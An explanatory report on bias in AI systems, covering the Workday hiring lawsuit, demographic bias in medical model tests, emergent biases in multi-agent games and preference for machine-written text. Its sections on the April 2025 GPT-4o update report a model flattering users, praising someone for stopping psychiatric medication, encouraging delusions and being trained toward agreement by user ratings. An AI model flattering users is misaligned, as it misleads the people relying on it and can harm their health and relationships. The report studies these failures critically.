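The best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, is against Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal court in California provisionally allowed people with age claims to sue together, and more than 15,000 have since joined.

In June 2026, the court also refused to dismiss claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the judge held that Workday's California headquarters gave those claims a sufficient basis.

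On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject the plaintiffs' request to represent wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Older scoring systems can do this kind of matching and ranking, so the case may have little to do with generative AI.

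Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argues that two companies built the features with different training data, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. The pymetrics records give this argument some support, because disparities varied greatly between positions. They also show why applicants want to sue the vendor, since someone rejected by many employers through the same software can seldom see enough of any one employer's decisions to prove a pattern.

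No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a hearing on whether to break up the group of age-discrimination claimants is set for March 9, 2027. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. An employer there remains liable for a biased rejection even if a vendor's software recommended it.

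## Health care and personal advice

Race and sex are irrelevant to whether someone can do an office job, but a doctor sometimes needs to know them. For example, a 30-year-old woman with stomach pain may need a pregnancy test, which a man would not. Paired tests of medical models are therefore harder to interpret than those of hiring models, because a difference between two answers may be medically justified.

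### Emergency patients with 32 backgrounds

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest of these tests in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the hospital where most of the work took place, reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes and were more likely to recommend no further tests for patients with low incomes.

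*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often. Some LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as other patients. Unnecessary procedures carry risks, and a patient who came in with a broken wrist may reasonably resent being referred to a psychiatrist.

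### When a difference is warranted

A label such as sex or income should affect medical advice only when it adds relevant information to the rest of the record. A patient's sex is relevant to assessing stomach pain, but not to deciding whether to X-ray a swollen ankle. Income does not help predict whether a scan will find a bleed. A doctor might discuss with the patient whether they can afford the scan, but should not leave it out because of their income.

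Social circumstances are harder to classify. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) points out that insurance and unstable housing can help predict what will happen to a patient, but can also encode existing inequities. For example, a model may be right to admit a man with an infected foot because he is homeless, since sending him back to the street is more dangerous than sending him to a home.

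Researchers have a few ways to decide which differences count as bias, none of them complete. One is to follow the official guidelines. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, studied triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The American triage scale has no explicit rules about race or sex, so they counted any difference by race or sex as bias, while accepting that sex can sometimes matter.

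Another way to decide whether answers should depend on a patient's identity is to ask experts. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders considered pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity, and judged that the answers should be the same for 91% of the pairs. In the remaining 9%, identical answers could be a mistake.

Patient outcomes have limits as a standard for judging triage, even though they look more objective. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) notes that outcomes cannot capture what the triage nurse knew at the time. Outcomes also depend on the care patients received. If a hospital treats women later than men, some of the women will do worse because they waited longer.

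The size of a difference matters even when some difference is justified. If a condition is twice as common in one group as in another, a model that recommends an assessment seven times as often for the first group has exaggerated a real pattern.

### The same care record for a man and a woman

Some medical software only summarises notes, which sounds safer than recommending treatment. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested such summaries using 617 real records of older people from a London local authority. Rickman made a second version of each record with the person's sex reversed, leaving out records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions.

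Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Google's Gemma did, and the contrast is clearest in its choice of words:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |

Gemma tended to describe men as unable to do things and women as managing despite their difficulties. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching summary for a woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men, and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma had mostly left out details from the women's records.

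The overall gap was modest, with Gemma using about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women. Its summaries of women scored as more positive in tone, so a developer who checked only for negative language about women would have found nothing wrong. But English councils allocate care according to need, so a more positive summary could lead a council to give a woman fewer hours of help.

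That last step is an inference, because no social worker used these summaries to make a decision. Gemma and Llama 3 were both small models from 2024. Rickman used Llama 3 to prepare the paired records, which may have made Llama 3's summaries more consistent.

### How much answers change anyway

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports that adding a demographic description to a medical question changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. Instability could account for a good part of this, because models often change their answers even when the question stays the same. The rate of such changes is called the noise floor. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which six models, given the same prompt again, took a different action between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time. The tasks differed, so the two results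 aren't directly comparable.

As with the unstable résumé scores, the direction of the changes helps to separate noise from bias. If describing patients as women makes ten triage decisions in 100 more urgent and ten less urgent, the model is unreliable, but women as a group don't wait longer.

Young and Matthews designed their own November 2026 test around this problem. They gave 17 models six cases of acute pain and 50 cases written by clinicians. They described each patient as a man or woman of one of four races, either stating race and sex outright or implying them only through a name. They compared each answer with the one generated for a White man with the same case and random seed.

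None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main panel remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Every difference in estimated pain was reliably smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The result for opioids is weaker because an earlier part of the study, with four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Human clinicians do show such gaps. In a study of one emergency department that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. A review of twenty years of American research found that patients from racial minorities received less pain treatment than White patients. In an experiment, half of the White medical trainees accepted myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and these trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower.

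Models trained on text from this medical system could therefore inherit its bias, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 did treat groups differently on the same clinician-written cases. The newer models seem to have improved, much as they did in hiring. But the four-model test could not rule out gaps of up to 20 points, so it could have missed one as large as the 11-point gap between men and women in that emergency department. The improvement also may not extend to every model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women.

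The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 705 dental X-rays. Labels for race and sex shifted the recommendations of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than 6% of one step on the rating scales. But without any labels, GPT-5.4 and Gemini diagnosed an impacted tooth in about 84% of the images, while Claude did so in 2.6%.

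At least one of the dental diagnoses was badly wrong, but Saravi and colleagues did not check them against the correct answers. They therefore describe their result as sensitivity to demographic cues and do not claim it shows clinical bias.

### Ambiguous patients

A label has more room to influence a diagnosis when the symptoms don't settle it. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 descriptions of patients, half of them clear cases of anorexia and half deliberately vague. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. The models diagnosed anorexia in nearly all the clear cases, whoever the patient was. Their diagnoses of the vague cases depended heavily on the label:

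| Patient described as | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |

Black patients received a diagnosis of depression two and a half times as often as White patients with identical symptoms, which is a very large gap. The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely to receive the diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio.

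Human clinicians also tend to miss anorexia in Black patients, poor patients and men, because many picture it as an illness of thin, affluent White girls. The models partly matched this pattern, diagnosing anorexia less often in Black, Latine and poor patients. But they diagnosed it more often in men than in women, and most often in Asian patients (46.4%), so they can't simply have copied the clinicians' stereotype.

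The instructions also allowed only one diagnosis. A psychiatrist faced with a vague case would normally keep several possibilities open and ask more questions, and a chatbot in ordinary use might do the same.

Triage models can also differ from the human pattern. Lee and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 190 real emergency cases. On a scale where 1 is most urgent, GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average score of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Three of the seven models rated White men least urgent, or tied for least urgent. The team suspects post-training caused these preferences but could not test this on commercial models. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, showed no significant difference.

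For comparison, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites Guerra-Adames and colleagues' study of more than 150,000 admissions to a hospital in Bordeaux, in which identical cases received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman. Researchers can estimate such a figure by training a language model to predict nurses' decisions, then switching the patient's sex and comparing the predictions. This measures the nurses' bias imperfectly, because the model may add associations from its own pretraining.

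Overall, the newer tests give less cause for concern about race and sex than Omar's results did, at least when the diagnosis is clear. There may be more cause for concern about poverty and illness. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit that found harmful changes when a record mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but none for race, language or insurance. Perhaps developers have trained their models to be careful about race and sex but have paid less attention to homelessness.

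### Advice without a doctor in between

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the general public in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for White patients.

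A larger problem, which affected everyone, was that ChatGPT Health often underestimated two emergencies, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes. In 33 of 64 responses to them, it advised the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital at once. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of these errors. In a separate check, ChatGPT Health recognised every textbook emergency, such as a stroke.

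Other people's comments about the symptoms affected the chatbot's advice. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% normally. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable. But a friend's opinion isn't a symptom, and a chatbot that gives it weight may also defer to its user's opinions.

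### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated someone for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

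OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives 1.0 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that agrees, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main one, the correction scores higher, 1.25 to 1.05. If it has twice the weight of the main one, agreement scores higher, 2.4 to 2.0. Changing only the weight therefore makes training favor agreement over correction.

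Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It now calls this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, concedes that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

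This is the company's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The explanation is still plausible because the effect matches what researchers had already found in raters' preferences.

### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested how sycophancy affects users. They first compared eleven models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. If people would take the user's side in 40 disputes out of 100, the models would do so in about 60.

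In the experiments that followed, participants considered a conflict with another person and received advice from either a sycophantic model or one that was more likely to disagree. Those advised by the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

The sycophantic answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If a man missed his sister's wedding after a quarrel about money, for example, a flattering answer might praise him for protecting his boundaries, while a better one would prompt him to consider how the day had been for her. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this neglect of the other person may explain why people became less willing to make peace, although they examined this only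 as an exploratory question.

Unwillingness to apologise isn't always harmful. Some people are right to stand firm, and a chatbot should not tell someone leaving a violent partner that both sides have a point. The experiments measured what people intended to do and did not track whether they did it. Wanting to use a chatbot again is also not the same as depending on it in the ordinary sense.

Flattery doesn't always increase trust. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, participants who could check a model's answers trusted it less when it was sycophantic. This may not apply to personal advice, because people can't look up who was right in a personal dispute the way they can look up a fact.

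### Distress and delusion

The most serious reports concern people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* described Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he was living in a simulation and advised him to give up his medication and cut off his family. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's heightened sycophancy contributed to his death.

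Such cases are good evidence that a chatbot can encourage a delusion, but poor evidence of how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year, whether or not they use chatbots. If a chatbot had 100 million adult users, 20,000 of them would have a first episode each year even if the chatbot harmed no one. To measure the harm, researchers would need to compare the rate among heavy users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots.

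A chatbot's agreement could plausibly strengthen a false belief. Suppose a user gives an odd idea a 20% chance of being true, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each time the chatbot agrees, the user's odds double. After five agreements they have gone from 4 to 1 against to 8 to 1 in favour, and the user is 89% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with any idea, its answers gave the user no evidence that this one was true.

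This user trusts the chatbot too much, but avoiding that mistake may not be enough. In a 2026 mathematical model, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Washington found that even an ideally rational user could spiral into a false belief, and that warning the user in advance did not fully prevent it. The model supports the idea that talking to a chatbot can lead to such spirals, but its users were hypothetical, so it can't estimate how often they occur.

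Researchers can more easily measure how a system responds to someone in distress. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis line banner when a patient described suicidal thoughts. For one 27-year-old, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Across a wider set of 14 cases, the banner appeared in only four. It also appeared more reliably for patients who had no specific method in mind than for those who did, even though a specific method signals greater risk. These rates describe the software's responses, not patient outcomes.

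### Why user ratings miss both harms

When an AI doesn't suggest a scan to a low-income patient, the patient sees a polite, sensible answer but not the one a richer patient gets. McCalla and colleagues note that a human patient can never observe how the same case would have gone under another identity. The patient may well press the thumbs-up button, having no reason not to.

Someone who gets sycophantic advice sees everything relevant and likes the advice. Demographic bias harms people based on their group membership, while sycophancy harms whoever brings a mistaken belief to the conversation. Sycophancy sometimes also harms a third person who never used the chatbot, like the sister in the example, who doesn't get to rate the answer.

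Satisfaction can therefore rise while harm increases. Suppose the user holds a mistaken belief in one conversation in ten. In those conversations, users approve of 85% of answers that agree with them and 60% of answers that correct them. In all other conversations, they approve of 80% of answers. If an update raises the share of mistaken beliefs that the model endorses from 40% to 90%, overall approval rises from 79.0% to 80.3%, which the company would see as a small improvement.

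Ratings are still useful for harms that people notice. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and a speech system that keeps misunderstanding one accent will probably get many of them. After withdrawing the update, the company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it may miss harmful advice that they remain satisfied with, such as advice that led a man to stop speaking to his sister.

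Complaints and incident reports have the same weakness. McCalla and colleagues cite an analysis in which bias and discrimination were among the most frequently reported harms from AI in health care, but these incidents still appeared to be substantially underreported.

The best-known evidence from real patients concerns an older kind of algorithm. Saravi and colleagues describe a widely used one that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Researchers could show this because they had both the algorithm's scores and records of the patients' health.

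Tests of a model's answers cannot replace records like these. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which real users left out symptoms or misapplied correct advice. For this reason, Omar's team planned to pilot models in hospitals. A council could similarly give care summaries to a random half of its social workers and compare the hours of help that men and women with similar needs then received. To study personal advice, researchers would have to contact users again months later and, where possible, also ask the other person in the quarrel.

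## Harms from the system's own behaviour

Most of the harms in hiring, health care and personal advice could plausibly be traced to what people had written or how they had rated answers. Other harms come from system-generated bias, whose direction matches nothing in the data or judgements the system was given. For example, a letting agent's chatbot might keep notes on past tenants and record that two people who applied on a Tuesday fell behind with the rent. If it then starts rejecting people because they applied on a Tuesday, it is acting on a bias it did not learn from people.

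Every trained model has some human input. The chatbot learned from human text how to spot patterns and what a bad tenant is. The claim that the bias came from the system itself applies only to the particular bias, in this case the one against people who apply on Tuesdays.

### A hiring game with four invented groups

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether models form such prejudices about groups of people. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2026. They adapted a game that psychologists had designed for human players. The model acts as a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, it fills one vacancy from four applicants, one from each of four invented groups: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It is told immediately whether the hire succeeded,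 and earns a point if so.

The jobs fall into four types according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rate high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither. Every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job, though this isn't in the instructions. Any way of choosing therefore earns 36 points on average, so a player who hires Aimas only as janitors would not score higher on average by choosing differently.

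The researchers measured segregation with a stratification index. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how widely a group's hires are spread across the job types:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

index = 2 − average entropy of the four groups

Here p is the share of a group's hires that went to each job type. With four equally common types, a group spread evenly across all of them has an entropy of 2 bits and scores 0. A group split evenly between two types has an entropy of 1 bit and scores 1, and a group confined to one type has an entropy of 0 and scores 2. If seven of a group's ten hires are janitors and one works in each of the other three types, its entropy is about 1.36 bits and it scores 0.64.

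Each model played the game 30 times under each style of prompt. These are some of the average scores:

| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each choice | 0.89 |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely fall evenly across four types. The index doesn't measure which groups got the better jobs, since a group confined to medicine scores the same as a group confined to cleaning. The frontier models were the strongest in their families when the researchers chose them, but all are now old.

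### How early luck decides later hires

Anyone who chooses repeatedly has to balance exploitation (repeating what has worked) against exploration (trying something else to learn more). The models explored too little. Each game has about ten vacancies of each type. Suppose a model hires a Tufa for the first medical job and keeps hiring Tufas for medical jobs until one fails. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so in about a third of games the model would never try anyone else as a doctor.

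Early failure does more damage. If the first Aima doctor fails and the model stops hiring Aimas as doctors, it never gets the evidence that would show the failure was bad luck. It then turns away good Aima doctors because an earlier one was unlucky.

Newer and larger models segregated the groups significantly more than older and smaller ones in the same family. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku, so Haiku must have scored about 0.22 or less, roughly what random assignment would give. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. Haiku may have been fair only because it made little use of those results.

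Models with better scores on BBQ, the question-answering test for stereotypes, tended to segregate more. BBQ gives a model separate questions and no feedback, so the test can't detect a bias that forms over 40 rounds.

### Whether the patterns were there from the start

A group that worked mostly as doctors in one game might work mostly as janitors in another. The researchers measured how much a group's jobs differed from one run to the next, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Frontier models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. If the models had hidden associations with the invented names, perhaps because "Tufa" sounds like a doctor's name, each group should have ended up in much the same jobs every time.

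In a variant of the game, the researchers replaced the invented names with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still segregated the groups heavily, scoring between 1.21 and 1.52 on the stratification index. But the differences between runs fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, because the models had inherited a bias and kept putting the same groups in the same jobs.

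By this standard, it is less clear that Claude Sonnet 4 created one of the most striking results itself. When it answered directly, its differences between runs were only 0.30, as low as one of the results with real racial labels. In a separate check, models filled single vacancies with no history to learn from, and Claude's 400 answers scored 0.234 on the stratification index. With 400 hires shared equally among the groups, chance alone would produce a score of only about 0.02, so Claude may have linked some of the names to some of the jobs from the start. Wu and colleagues treat Claude's score as evidence of no prior association because it is below the 0.25 for random assignment, but that baseline comes from games with 40 hires. Most of the other models scored lower on this check, and their patterns varied much more between runs, so the general finding doesn't depend on Claude.

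### What reduced the segregation

Reasoning before each choice helped only slightly in most models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, had no significant effect in three of the four models tested. Telling the models to be fair, or describing Toma City as a place that values diversity, sometimes helped, but never nearly as much as rewarding them for variety, which was the most effective remedy.

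In that version, each hire earned a bonus of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that type of job. Over ten vacancies of one type, hiring the same group every time earns 2.9, while rotating through all four groups earns 6.7. Nearly every model then scored below the level expected from random assignment, since deliberate rotation spreads people more evenly than chance. Gemini was the exception and remained biased.

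In a version where the groups really did differ, with each secretly suited to one type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires. It also rewards the model for choosing people by group, which employment law in many countries restricts for race and sex.

Giving the model more information about each person seems more practical. Wu and colleagues tested this in a second game where models assigned refugees from four small ethnic groups to Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average, and adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. With more details, a model can attribute successful placements to other traits, so it relies less on ethnicity. Because the index measures sorting by ethnicity, a lower value would not show whether the model had begun sorting people by age instead.

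### Is the habit itself learned from people?

People also jump to conclusions, and models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so one could argue that the models inherited their tendency not to explore from people. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) gives this argument some support. In four studies of economic decisions, GPT-4o and Qwen followed reported human behaviour even when the report clearly did not reveal anyone's preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that scientific papers about bias could become self-fulfilling in this way. The Toma City game had appeared in a psychology journal with the same group names, so some of the models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

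False stereotypes about groups can arise without human examples, merely from choosing whatever has worked so far. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, showed this in simple mathematical models of decision-making, which had not been trained on any text, and in experiments with 2,404 people.

Later training also seems to strengthen the habit. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on choices with uncertain rewards, using either reinforcement learning or example decisions. The trained models were more prone to stop exploring too early than the pretrained ones. Even those that learned from a standard rule that deliberately tries neglected options became greedier than the rule. If the habit came only from imitating web text, this training should not have strengthened it. Imitation also doesn't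 explain why models in the hiring game segregated the groups so much more than people did.

The system may still have partly inherited its habit of generalising too soon, but it did not inherit the direction of the resulting bias, because nothing in the training data could make Aimas janitors in one game and Rekus janitors in the next.

### How much the game says about real hiring

A player can do well without exploring when the success rate is 90%, but few real vacancies are that easy to fill. Wu and colleagues therefore cut the rate to 10%. Segregation generally fell, but only two combinations of model and prompt scored below the random level. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first.

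They also tried more realistic success rates, which ranged from 6% to 87% depending on the job and came from GPT-4o's estimates of how many people could succeed in each. GPT-4o, the fairest model at the 10% rate, then scored 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first. The high success rate explains only part of the original result.

Another version gave each group a different success rate in each type of job, between 75% and 90%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to explore, but the task was close to impossible. A player who spread 40 hires evenly across four groups and four job types would see only two or three people from each group in each job, far too few to distinguish a 90% success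 rate from an 85% one.

Real hiring differs more in other ways. An employer may need a year to find out whether someone was a good choice, and a résumé contains much more than the name of a group. This kind of bias also cannot form unless the model has access to its earlier decisions, which rules out software that reads each résumé in a fresh conversation, as in most of the tests with real names. An AI agent that keeps notes on past hires could develop it. An audit before deployment would not find the bias because it would not exist yet, and a different group might be disadvantaged at each employer.

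### Bias that forms between models

Models increasingly exchange messages with other models, which is another way new biases can arise. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied groups of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see only its last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

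The whole population nevertheless settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds. Across repeated runs, some letters won more often than others with every model, whereas equally attractive letters should have won equally often. The order of the list can't explain this, because the researchers shuffled it for each copy at every step.

The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B with no history chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, not significantly different from half. They chose it 48.7% of the time in the second encounter and 56.3% in the third. Copies with more experience then passed this preference on to others, because choosing M was now more likely to produce a match.

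The bias toward M arose because Llama responded differently to mirror-image histories. After a copy of the model played M while its partner played Q, and then played Q in the next encounter while its partner played M, it chose M 84.8% of the time. With every Q and M swapped, an unbiased model would choose Q just as often, but Llama chose it only 45.1% of the time.

The individual model was unbiased only while it had no memory. It already tended to prefer M after certain histories, which a test with an empty history could not reveal. That preference might be inherited, since Q is among the rarest letters in English. Ashery and colleagues found the same effect with other pairs of letters and in models without post-training, so neither this pair nor post-training can fully explain it.

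The share of stubborn dissenters needed to overturn a settled convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 switched from Q to M without any dissenters.

Chatbots that agree on a letter hurt no one, but people would be harmed if, for example, many copies of a model sorted insurance claims and came to treat the same harmless feature as suspicious. Claimants with that feature would face delays, and the insurer would have found nothing wrong when it tested a single copy. No one has yet shown this happening. Ashery and colleagues used only identical copies of models that are now old, paired them at random, and left conventions about gender and race to future work.

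### The order of the options

Changing the order of a list can change which item a language model chooses, even though it shouldn't change which item is best. The position of each word affects the model's calculations, so reordering the same options can change its choice when the decision is close.

In an experiment on herding, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people preferred early positions far more strongly than most models did. Models that favour the first option could have learned this preference from human choices, but a single human habit can't also explain why many other models favour later options. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which models chose between two descriptions of the same thing. They chose the description listed first between 11% and 92% of the time, depending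 on the model and the texts.

Measurements of how much the order of options affects a model's answers vary widely. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on about 3 of 246 items when the options were rotated through every starting position. Those were sorting tasks with clear answers, and the model got at least 96% of them right. The effect was far larger in Roy and colleagues' audit, where models compared job applicants. Order probably matters most when the options are hard for the model to tell apart.

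Longer lists also strengthen models' bias towards the options at the top. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models on lists of up to 160 options, with the right answers spread evenly through them. As the lists grew, the models' choices moved steadily towards the top, most strongly in smaller models. An employer who pastes 160 job applications into one prompt would therefore tend to overlook the applicants at the bottom.

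Asking models to reason step by step reduces position bias in almost all of them, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. A user can also run the comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie. That takes two runs for two options, and trying every rotation of a list of 160 would take 160 runs.

These harms fall on people by chance. For example, if a seller's kettle comes last in a shopping assistant's list, the seller may lose a sale to a worse kettle, and neither the seller nor the customer who buys it is likely to find out.

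### A preference for machine-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Żatuchin re-analysed. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write a description of each. The same models then had to choose between a human description and a machine-written one, seeing each pair in both orders.

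On average, the models chose the machine-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. The machine-written texts could have been better, so the comparison with human judges matters. The judges preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones only 36% of the time, while the five models preferred them between 77% and 95% of the time.

Order effects probably hid some of this preference. Suppose that in 40 of 100 pairs a model always chooses whichever description comes first, and that in the other 60 it chooses the machine-written text 45 times, or 75% of the time. Because each pair appears in both orders, the model also chooses the machine-written text in half of the 40 position-driven pairs. This lowers the overall figure to (45 + 20)/100, or 65%.

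Żatuchin found no sign that models recognise and favour their own writing. For products, the models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points and could be due to chance. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a difference of five points. The models therefore seem to favour machine-written text in general.

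The most likely mechanism is familiarity. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. Text from one chatbot tends to be predictable to another because their makers trained them on similar material. A model can have this preference without copying anyone's opinion of the writing.

This preference may not be entirely the system's own. The raters who trained these models may have liked smooth, well-organised answers, and the models may have applied that taste to advertisements. The human judges in Laurito's experiment had a different taste, but they were not the people who rated the chatbots' answers during training.

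The five models are now old, but the problem has not disappeared. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026) compared a model's scores for short stories with those of human judges, with authorship hidden from both. The model gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, value, creativity and three other qualities. These scores differed greatly from the human ones. This is evidence about only one AI judge, but many developers and publishers would like to use AI judges.

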